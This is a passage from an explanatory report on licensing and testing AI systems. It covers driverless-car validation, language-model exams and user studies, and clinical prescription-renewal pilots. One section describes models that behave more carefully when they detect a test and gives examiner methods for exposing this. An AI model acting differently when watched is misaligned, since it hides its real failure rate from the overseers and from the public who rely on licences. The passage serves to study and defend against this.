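Later work has tried to make the method more robust. Testers choose dangerous manoeuvres partly by guessing how the car will react, and a bad guess wastes runs, so *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the simulated traffic to the vehicle under test. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) had already used neural networks to choose samples when many quantities are uncertain at once. Crashes are so rare that a learning program gets little feedback about what causes them. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes giving the program more frequent feedback by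 using a risk field, which scores how dangerous a situation is.

### Whether the simulator resembles the road

A precise estimate from an unrealistic simulator is still wrong. Developers can check a simulator by running the same concrete scenario in simulation and on a track, then comparing when the car detected a pedestrian, when it braked and where it stopped. They can also run the car's perception software on a real recording and a simulated version of the same scene to see whether it detects the same objects in both.

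Simulated traffic also needs a statistical check. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained a model of urban traffic on recorded vehicle movements. They compared it with real traffic on ordinary measures, such as speed and following distance, and on crash rates, crash types and near misses. The crash and near-miss measures matter more here, because a simulator can get everyday driving right and emergencies wrong.

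Comparing only passes and failures is a weaker check on a simulator than it looks. Suppose 50 paired runs have the same result on the track and in the simulator. By the 3/n rule, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 6% of such runs. If it reports one failure in 1,000 runs but wrongly passes one run in 100, it misses ten failures for every one it reports. Comparing measurements, such as stopping distance, is more informative. If the simulator always stopped the car half a metre too soon, testers would notice within a few runs and could correct it.

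Some differences between simulation and real driving are hard to measure. Camera software may respond to a feature of the simulated images that no person would notice. Real pedestrians hesitate, wave the car on or turn back, while a simulated one may walk at a constant speed whatever the car does. Simulation is therefore most convincing when it extends track results to similar conditions, and least convincing as the only evidence of how people and the car will react to each other.

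### Scenarios nobody listed

Even a perfect simulator tests only what someone has put into it. Automated search can find combinations that engineers would not have thought of, but it cannot produce a chain across a driveway if nobody has modelled one.

Developers can at least estimate how much is missing. Suppose a fleet sorts the unusual events it meets into types. The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use for undiscovered species, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new type:

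P(new type) ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events seen)

If many types have turned up only once, there are probably many others just as rare that haven't turned up yet.

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, with 40 types seen only once, the next event has a 0.4% chance of being a new type. A new type should therefore appear about every 250,000 miles. If the car mishandles one new type in 100 badly enough to cause a serious crash, these unlisted scenarios alone would cause 0.04 serious crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. This estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its events, since categories like "animal in road" and "loose horse at night" give different counts of new types. An authority should therefore check whether new types are becoming rarer under a fixed sorting scheme.

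Waymo's recalls give a rough real-world rate. By November 2026 they had involved at least seven kinds of situation, including floods, school buses and police hand signals, or about one for every 50 million driverless miles. This rate counts only problems serious enough for a recall, but it includes situations that any sensible list of test scenarios would contain, such as the roadworks that led Waymo to withdraw from freeways. Listing a scenario doesn't ensure that the tests cover the variants that matter.

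A system can also respond to situations it does not recognise by coming to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which California's rules call a minimal risk condition. This helps with many unlisted scenarios. But the car must detect that something is wrong, and stopping can be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance.

### What a safety case adds

A pile of test results doesn't explain why they justify a licence. A **safety case** has to, by arguing from the evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles, it might rest on five claims:

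- The scenarios cover the ways in which this happens in the licensed area.
- The system passes them often enough.
- The simulator predicts what the real car does.
- The cars on the road have the tested software, clean sensors and working brakes.
- The company will notice if conditions change, and will act.

A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim. Excellent results on the second claim are worth little if the third is doubtful. Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each claim, their confidence in the whole argument may be as little as 75%.

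Safety cases fail when their evidence doesn't support their claims. A developer might cite thousands of passed tests as proof that its list of scenarios is complete, although those tests came from the list. It might also rely on an engineer's opinion about something nobody has measured. A long document can make such gaps harder to find.

Safety cases also fail when their writers look only for evidence of safety. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

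An authority can make a safety case less likely to be one-sided by requiring the developer to present the best evidence against each claim and explain why it isn't decisive. It can also pay independent reviewers to look for flaws in the case. The reviewers should see failed tests and abandoned versions as well as the material the developer selected.

### California's 2026 regulations

California combines exposure, direct tests and a safety case. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules, approved on 28 April, under which a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy driverless vehicles commercially. The rules also allow heavy vehicles, rated at 10,001 pounds or more, to take part for the first time.

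| Requirement, in miles | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Total before driverless deployment | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Allowed from elsewhere | No allowance stated | Up to 800,000 |
| New miles to change the scope | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles in each phase. A truck company may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase outside California, but it must report that testing as California requires. According to California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the summary of that testing should cover the same or comparable conditions. This limits how far a company can rely on easy miles in another state, though much depends on what the department accepts as comparable.

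As a statistical test, 50,000 miles is very weak. With no crashes over that distance, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 32 times the national rate of reported crashes for human drivers in 2013. A fleet that crashed ten times as often as those drivers would still have a 39% chance of recording no crashes. Showing with the same confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, 5,500 times as many. For trucks, 500,000 miles without a crash would lower the upper bound to 6 crashes per million miles, still about three times the human rate.

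The requirement makes more sense as a screen for common faults. A fault that appears every 5,000 miles should turn up about ten times in 50,000. The safety driver will prevent many crashes, so the department also collects other evidence. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over because the system has failed at the driving task, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. This stops a company from using its own simulator to remove awkward events from the record. Companies must also report hard braking and, for driverless cars, any time one gets stuck in a traffic lane.

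Before using public roads, a company must test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the intended scope as closely as practicable. Its safety case must address 14 subjects, from system design to remote assistance and misuse by passengers. The rules suggest but do not require that the safety case explain how testing covers both "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". The department would do better to require this explanation, since it is the hardest part of the argument.

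Seven kinds of change to a driverless testing permit require a new application, including a new type of road, a new area, a top speed more than 15 mph higher and an extra hour of operation each day. A new software version does not require one, although it can change the system's behaviour more than the extra hour does.

The final decision rests on judgement. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the department must find that a system poses no "unreasonable risk" before allowing deployment, but the rules don't define the term. Companies objected that the safety-case requirement went further than industry definitions, but the department disagreed. The department may bring in outside experts to review a safety case. Some discretion is unavoidable when mileage is such weak evidence, but the department should publish its reasons so that outsiders can see which claims persuaded it.

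Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test self-driving trucks in August 2026, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued the California DMV over its truck rules, according to *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (CBS News, 2026).

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Its general approach includes no exposure rule like California's. The companion technical regulation requires simulation, track tests and road tests, along with a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after deployment, as summarised in *ADS* (2026)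 on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. In March the drafting group's co-chair said the texts relied more on the safety case, management system and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report.

That choice avoids a fixed list that developers could train for, and it suits systems with very different scopes. However, two national authorities could disagree about the same safety case, as two flight instructors can about the same pilot. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers how to judge a simulator's credibility and how systems should perform in normal, critical and failure situations. Authorities could test their consistency by separately assessing the same few safety cases.

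A week before the vote, the British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares driving systems with "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The UN regulation uses nearly the same words.

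In June 2026 the government consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed ten safety principles to put the standard into practice. Their topics include vehicle control, traffic law, hazards, road and weather conditions, and other road users. One requires vehicles to "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively", which would count against the car that passed the parked van at 30 mph.

The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the next few years and because crash rates vary between roads. At around five deaths per billion vehicle miles, roughly the British rate in 2023, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver, and more to show that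 it matched a careful one.

Assessors will therefore look at how automated vehicles behave. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt the framework its examiners use to automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding test for automated lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

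The British government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This relies on the matching assumption, which is less reliable for software than for people. Assessors therefore need many more scenarios than a human driving test contains, including rare ones and ones that seem easy.

The principles were still a draft, and the consultation on them was due to close on 9 September 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the final statement is due before Parliament in 2027, and Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, gives late 2027 for the full framework. Once vehicles are authorised, the transport secretary must report each year on how safely they perform. The first fleets will be small, so those reports should include near misses and hard braking as well as deaths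 and injuries.

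## Exams and task tests for language models

A driving test is much like the job itself, because the examiner watches the candidate drive. Language models have mostly been tested with written exams, because thousands of questions already exist and a computer can mark the answers in minutes. Models can now pass the exams American doctors must pass to be licensed, but an authority would need to know much more to judge whether a model can advise patients.

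Suppose a model scores 90% on a medical exam and a health service wants to use it to tell people at home whether their symptoms need urgent care. The score supports that use only if the model worked out the answers instead of remembering them, and would do about as well on problems the exam left out. People at home must also give the model the relevant information, understand the advice and act on it. Exam scores modestly predict how new doctors' patients fare, but a doctor is trained to ask the right questions, and the exam doesn't have to test everything a doctor can do.

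### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include the exam and its answers. Take a model that can answer 55% of fresh questions, on an exam with a pass mark of 60%. If one question in eight has leaked and the model has memorised those answers, its expected score is

0.125 × 100% + 0.875 × 55% ≈ 61%

and it passes.

The surest way to prevent a model from learning an exam's answers in training is to use an exam published after the model's training data ends. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) tested two OpenAI models on a school mathematics exam, then repeated the procedure with the 2024 exam, which appeared online seven months after the models' training data ended.

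Examiners can also keep some questions secret. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) published 1,100 legal and financial problems but held back others to detect leaks in later models. A model that does much better on the published problems than on equally hard secret ones has probably seen the published ones. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the examiner has to send the secret questions there, which exposes them to the developer. An authority should therefore retire questions after using them or forbid the developer to keep them.

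The answer key can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically meaningless reference answers. The sample was limited to questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam. A flawless physicist would score about 84% on those 99 questions. A model that scored much higher would be suspect, because some of its answers would have to match the mistakes in the key.

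### What an exam leaves out

Most exam questions are short and have one right answer, but a client's problem may be long, vague and missing a crucial fact. For *PRBench*, 182 legal and financial professionals wrote problems like those they met at work. Each problem came with 10 to 30 marking criteria, weighted from +10 for something essential to −10 for a mistake that would ruin the answer. On the harder half of the problems, the best models of late 2025 scored 0.39 out of 1 in finance and 0.37 in law. Those scores are out of date, but the format is much closer to professional work than a multiple-choice exam is.

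The results also show why a total score is a poor basis for a licence. In law, GPT-5 led on accuracy and beat Grok 4 Fast by more than 10% on correct procedure, but Grok 4 Fast was well ahead at disclosing risks and ethical problems. An examiner might assume that a lawyer who is good at one of these is also good at the other, and test only one, but should test a model on both.

A total score can also hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose a perfect answer earns 70 points. One answer gets 50 because it leaves out some useful details. Another earns 60 but loses 10 for telling the client to ignore a court deadline. Both score 50, but only the second could lose the client the case. An authority should therefore set a separate limit on dangerous errors, so that good work elsewhere cannot offset them.

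Open-ended answers are harder to mark. Akyürek and colleagues used language models as markers and compared their judgements with those of experts on 101 tasks. The average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.6 both between the better automated markers and the experts and between one expert and another. The better automated markers therefore agreed with experts about as closely as experts agreed with each other, but that agreement was too weak to settle a borderline pass.

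Sifakis raises a more basic difficulty with measuring how much a test covers. Engineers can count how many of an ordinary program's instructions their tests have run, but nobody has a comparable measure for the requests people might make of a language model, because a small change of wording can alter the meaning and very different sentences can ask for the same thing. This makes it very hard to show that a test covers everything, though a random sample of real users' requests can still give a failure rate.

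### When people use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study, tested how much a model helps when ordinary people use it. The study used ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

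The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website. Participants imagined they had the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

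| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The group without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, though that still implies a success rate below half. All four groups chose the right level of care about equally often, 43% of the time overall.

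In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were correct, and participants were poor at picking them out. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

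Exam questions don't test how a model handles missing information, because a doctor has already chosen the relevant facts and written them down. Bean and colleagues checked whether an exam would have predicted their results, using 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams about the same ten conditions. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, the exam score was above 80% while the success rate among users was below 20%.

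Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real participants. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The scenarios that were hard for the simulated patients were also not the ones that people found hard. A more realistic simulation might match people more closely, but an authority would have to check it against real users first, just as developers of driverless cars have to check a simulator against tests on a track.

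The study's participants were not ill, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it more fully or more confusedly than someone reading about one. The researchers collected the data in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. The failure rates therefore shouldn't be applied to current models. But a developer who believes a new model has fixed the problem can repeat the experiment in a few weeks, and it is reasonable to ask for this before a licence covers advice to the public.

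Models can help in real clinics when the task suits them. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool that checked their notes and warned of likely mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed the care found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Both organisations had an interest in a good result, and fewer errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients. The tool might work better than a chatbot for the public because clinicians know which facts matter and can recognise a bad suggestion. The two results are therefore compatible, and a licence to check clinicians' notes shouldn't extend to advising patients at home.

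### What examiners take for granted in people

Sifakis argues that passing a driving test or a final medical exam would not be enough for a machine. When a person passes a driving test, we assume they have qualities the examiner never measured, such as a mental model of the world, a sense of what other drivers intend, and the ability to make ethical judgements in unforeseen situations. After a medical exam, we similarly assume empathy, judgement and the ability to explain a decision. A machine could give the same answers without any of these. People also risk punishment if they break the rules, and Sifakis notes that jailing a machine makes no sense.

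One reply is that people are opaque too. An examiner cannot see a learner's mental model, and doctors can be wrong about why they made a decision. If a licence required access to the candidate's inner workings, nobody could get one. In some ways a model is easier to examine than a person, because researchers can give it the same case a thousand times, change one word at a time and record its internal activity.

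That reply is right about opacity, but it doesn't make a human exam suitable for a machine. We trust the driving test because we have decades of evidence about how people drive after passing it, and because new drivers are much like earlier ones. We have hardly any such evidence for models. Authorities could collect it by licensing models for narrow tasks and comparing their test scores with the harm they later cause. If several models passed the same test and then worked safely, a pass would be better evidence of safety, at least for similarly built models.

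Sifakis wants the people and organisations that build and run AI systems to bear the responsibility, and a licence can require this. The threat of liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but the authority still has to find out whether the system works.

### Right on average and right every time

A system that gets 98% of its tasks right sounds reliable. But if its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that it finishes 50 tasks without an error is

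0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

For a 95% chance of finishing all 50, it would have to get about 99.9% of individual tasks right.

Mistakes are often not independent. If a system did thousands of 50-task jobs and failed every task in 2% of them but none in the rest, its average accuracy per task would still be 98%, and 98% of the jobs would be free of errors. An authority therefore needs to know how the mistakes are distributed as well as how many there are.

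Repeating the same question helps to show whether a model's errors are random or consistent. If the model has a 2% chance of getting any question wrong on each attempt, taking the majority answer from three attempts would cut the error rate to about 0.12% and raise the chance of completing 50 tasks without an error to 94%. If the model always fails the same 2% of questions, voting would make no difference, but the authority might be able to identify those questions and exclude them from the scope.

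An exam normally records only one answer to each question, but a language model can be retested more often than most human candidates would tolerate. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* reports that both models it tested sometimes got a question wrong after getting it right before. The researchers had the models retake the whole exam and asked them three selected questions 20 times each. They also asked o1-preview one question 250 times to see whether majority voting would correct a wrong answer.

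Newer models are inconsistent too, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related versions, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five scored 100% when one success was enough, so they could evidently do this kind of task, but not reliably.

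The exam concentrates on known weak spots, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts. These figures are therefore not failure rates for everyday questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. A licence limited to written material would avoid many of these failures. The exam also consists of single questions, so it doesn't test how an agent that works for hours can build on its own earlier mistake.

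Repeating the same test cases is no substitute for adding new ones. Suppose a model passes 30 cases ten times each. If its success depends on the case, the examiner has only 30 independent results, and the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate close to 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give. A good test therefore needs many cases to estimate how often the model fails, and enough repeats of each to see whether it fails the same ones every time.

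### Different tasks, different success rates

Even an accurate, consistent score may apply to only part of a job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well the company's own agents did on the research tasks its staff gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates:

| Task | Period in 2026 | Completed without human help |
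|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person two to four hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October | 25% |

A licence for "AI research" based on the 46% average would be too strict for monitoring and far too generous for writing serving code. Like a fleet's total crash rate, the average depends on the mix of tasks. The agents would succeed 52% of the time if a team split its requests equally between those two tasks, but 74% if nine in ten were for monitoring. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise between March and October cannot be attributed to improvement alone.

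The figures count only tasks that the agents finished without human help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as failing 75% of complex coding tasks, but some of those attempts may have needed only a small correction. Success without help is the right measure for a system that will work alone, but if the system will work with an engineer, the authority would also want to know how much help it needed and whether the engineer noticed its mistakes.

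A task with a higher success rate is not necessarily safer. Colleagues who review and test all new code will catch many of the agents' mistakes before anyone uses the code, but a problem that an agent misses in a training run nobody else is watching might go unnoticed for days. The authority should therefore set the required success rate for each task according to what a failure would do and who would catch it. Hospitals make a similar judgement when they trust a trainee surgeon with one operation but not another.

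If a licence covered 40 tasks and the authority wanted 95% confidence that the failure rate on each was below 1%, the model would have to pass every one of about 300 cases per task, or 12,000 in all. Writing and marking that many realistic cases would be expensive, but the model could probably attempt them all in a few days. Deciding how finely to divide the work is harder, since "writing serving code" covers both a one-line change and a new system. A task is probably too broad if the model does much worse on some parts of it than on others and failures on those parts could cause serious harm.

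### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Everything so far depends on a model behaving the same way in a test and at work, but it may behave differently if something in its surroundings suggests a test. Test cases are often tidier than real ones, with invented names, a complete set of documents and an obvious opportunity for the model to do something wrong. A model can learn to respond differently to such cues without anyone intending it, for example because its training rewarded careful behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests.

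In an example from outside AI, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. The cars would have kept passing more laboratory tests of the same kind. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

Let r be a model's failure rate when it takes its surroundings to be a test, s its failure rate when it doesn't, and q the share of real work that it mistakes for a test. Its failure rate at work is

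qr + (1 − q)s

Suppose a model recognises every test and also mistakes 5% of its real work for tests. If it fails 0.1% of the tasks it takes for tests and 2% of the others, it would fail about 1.9% of its real work, 19 times the rate the examiner measures. Running ten times as many tests would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate but no information about the 2% rate.

The proof by Shakhovska and colleagues about inputs that never vary during testing applies to signs that a model is being tested. If every test contains such a sign, no statistic calculated from the answers can show what the model would do without it. When outsiders can use a model only through its developer's service, the researchers suggest getting evidence from inside the model through audits at the developer's premises or agreements that give third-party evaluators deeper access. Methods for reading a model's internal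 activity are imperfect, so an authority shouldn't rely on them alone.

Examiners can make tests harder to recognise by using real past cases, including messy and boring ones. They can also run the same cases with and without a statement that this is a test. A difference in behaviour would be a clear warning, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because the model might have recognised the test both times. The most direct check is to mix test cases into the system's ordinary work, with safeguards so that wrong answers cannot hurt anyone.

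A model that mistakes real work for a simulation can also be dangerous, because it may act recklessly if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. Test results are more trustworthy if a model behaves carefully whether it believes a task is real or simulated, so a licensing authority should test for this directly.

### A test for a tenants' adviser

Suppose a city wants to license a model to advise tenants who have received an eviction notice. The model's most dangerous mistake would be to give the wrong deadline for replying to the court, since a tenant who misses the actual deadline could lose their home. The examiners could begin with several hundred real notices and recruit tenants to ask the model for help. Some tenants would photograph the notice badly, forget to mention an earlier letter or misunderstand the model's answer, and the test should include these mistakes.

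The examiners would then make some cases harder. A tenant might insist on a date that contradicts the notice, paste in advice from another country or change the story halfway through. The test should also include easy cases. The examiners would run each case several times with different wording and count it as passed only if the model gave a safe answer every time.

The developer should not see the cases in advance, and each new version should face some fresh ones. The test will also need replacing as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the research-related abilities they track are also getting harder to measure. An old test that every model passes can still catch a version that has got worse, but the authority cannot use it to decide whether to allow more difficult work.

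The examiners would mark the test by recording what each tenant decided to do after the conversation, because a tenant may stop reading an answer before reaching the correct deadline. They would count wrong deadlines separately from minor omissions and compare the results with those of tenants who used a leaflet or spoke to a human adviser.

If the test then predicted a dangerous mistake in one conversation in 200, the city should expect about ten in the first 2,000 real conversations. Reviewers could check those conversations against the notices and the court's records. If they found 30 dangerous mistakes, the difference would be much too large to be chance. The city should then restrict the licence, for example by requiring a human adviser to confirm every deadline, until the developer and the examiners work out what the test missed.

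## Clinical AI: counted cases, pass marks and proposed licences

Since January 2026, an AI system in Utah has been renewing prescriptions while doctors check its decisions. This is a **staged release**, meaning deployment in steps, with less human review as the system meets set conditions. Utah decides when to reduce review mainly by counting cases, and in one pilot it also sets pass marks.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the scheme and can set aside a state rule for one company for up to a year at a time, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. For medicine, that agency is usually the division that licenses doctors. The office's first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video appointments with doctors.

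### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in the title.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent dose or schedule. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

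In its application, Doctronic cited more than 14 million chats since 2023 and a study, co-written by Doctronic's founders, of 500 urgent-care appointments in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both are weak evidence about prescription renewals. Urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a long-term drug still suits the patient.

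Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, has a similar agreement, which the Utah Department of Commerce summarises.

| Phase | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| 2. A doctor reviews every renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
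| 3. A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases. The signed agreement requires doctors to check all renewals for those 1,000 patients.

Doctronic's agreement lists several measures for the state to watch, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure for any of them. Its original condition for leaving phase 1 was therefore close to a rule based on exposure alone, though the state could judge the results as it liked. Legion's terms require a stated level of performance as well as exposure.

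### What the pass marks can detect

Legion's system can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, because a fifth would lower agreement to exactly 98%. With four, the 95% upper bound on its true disagreement rate is about 3.6%. It can have at most nine in the next 1,000 requests, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6%.

An authority should also ask how often good and bad systems would pass. The binomial distribution gives the answer if each request has the same chance of a disagreement, independently of the others:

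| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Close to zero |

A system with a 3% disagreement rate therefore has about a one in eight chance of passing phase 1. It would almost certainly fail phase 2, but in that phase patients may get the drug before a doctor reviews the decision. Its tenth disagreement would come after about 330 requests on average. The system can no longer pass at that point, so the state should bring back full review then rather than wait until doctors have checked all 1,000.

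The second pass mark is also hard for some good systems to meet. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% fails slightly more than half the time. Testing more cases would not help, because a system whose true rate is right at the pass mark will always have a roughly even chance of passing.

### How a system can agree with doctors and still be unsafe

Most renewals are routine, so a system can agree with doctors nearly all the time without being able to recognise a dangerous case. If doctors would refuse one renewal in 200, a program that approved every renewal would disagree with them 0.5% of the time and have a 96% chance of meeting both of Legion's pass marks.

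Reviewers can catch such a program only if they report separately how many unsuitable requests it stopped. The first 250 requests would contain only one or two unsuitable ones on average, with a 29% chance of containing none, so the state could add simulated patients with known dangers, such as a new drug that interacts badly with the old one.

Doctors and the AI can also agree because they are missing the same information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not their laboratory results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. For example, a patient with diabetes who takes metformin may not know that their kidney function has worsened. If they tell the AI that nothing has changed, it may recommend a renewal, and a doctor who reads the same interview may approve it. This counts as agreement,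 although a recent blood test might have changed both decisions. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient on lisinopril, but Doctronic's system cannot.

The office considered requiring access to patients' records, but decided instead that Doctronic should ask to retrieve them or offer a free telehealth appointment, and that patients could refuse both. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude many of the people who find renewals hardest to get. The office also pointed out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills using only dispensing records.

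This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine them, and that past records matter most in long-term illness. The pilot could measure how much the missing information matters by taking patients who do share their records and having one doctor decide from the AI's interview alone and another from the interview and the full record. Comparing their decisions would show how often doctors agree with the AI only because they haven't seen the record.

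Counting disagreements also gives each one equal weight, whether the doctor would have preferred a 30-day supply to a 90-day one or has spotted a likely haemorrhage. Doctronic rates the risk in each disagreement. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed ratings from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", with no serious safety incidents. A pass mark based on those ratings would be better than one based on agreement alone. It could, for example, allow several trivial disagreements but no serious ones.

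### A harm of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a system's renewals seriously harm one patient in 10,000. The 1,250 cases in the first two phases would contain an average of 0.125 such harms, with an 88% chance of none. By the 3/n rule, 1,250 cases without a serious harm put the upper bound on the harm rate at about 1 in 420, 24 times the actual rate in this example. At a million renewals a year, the system would seriously harm about 100 people, but those 1,250 cases would be consistent with as many as 2,400.

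Random sampling in phase 3 will not find the problem quickly either. If the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and doctors review 5%, a harmful one will turn up in the sample about once every 20 months. Even then, the reviewer may see nothing wrong in the interview, because the harm comes later. Doctronic must report bad outcomes it learns of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. The state would learn more by linking renewals to hospital and pharmacy records.

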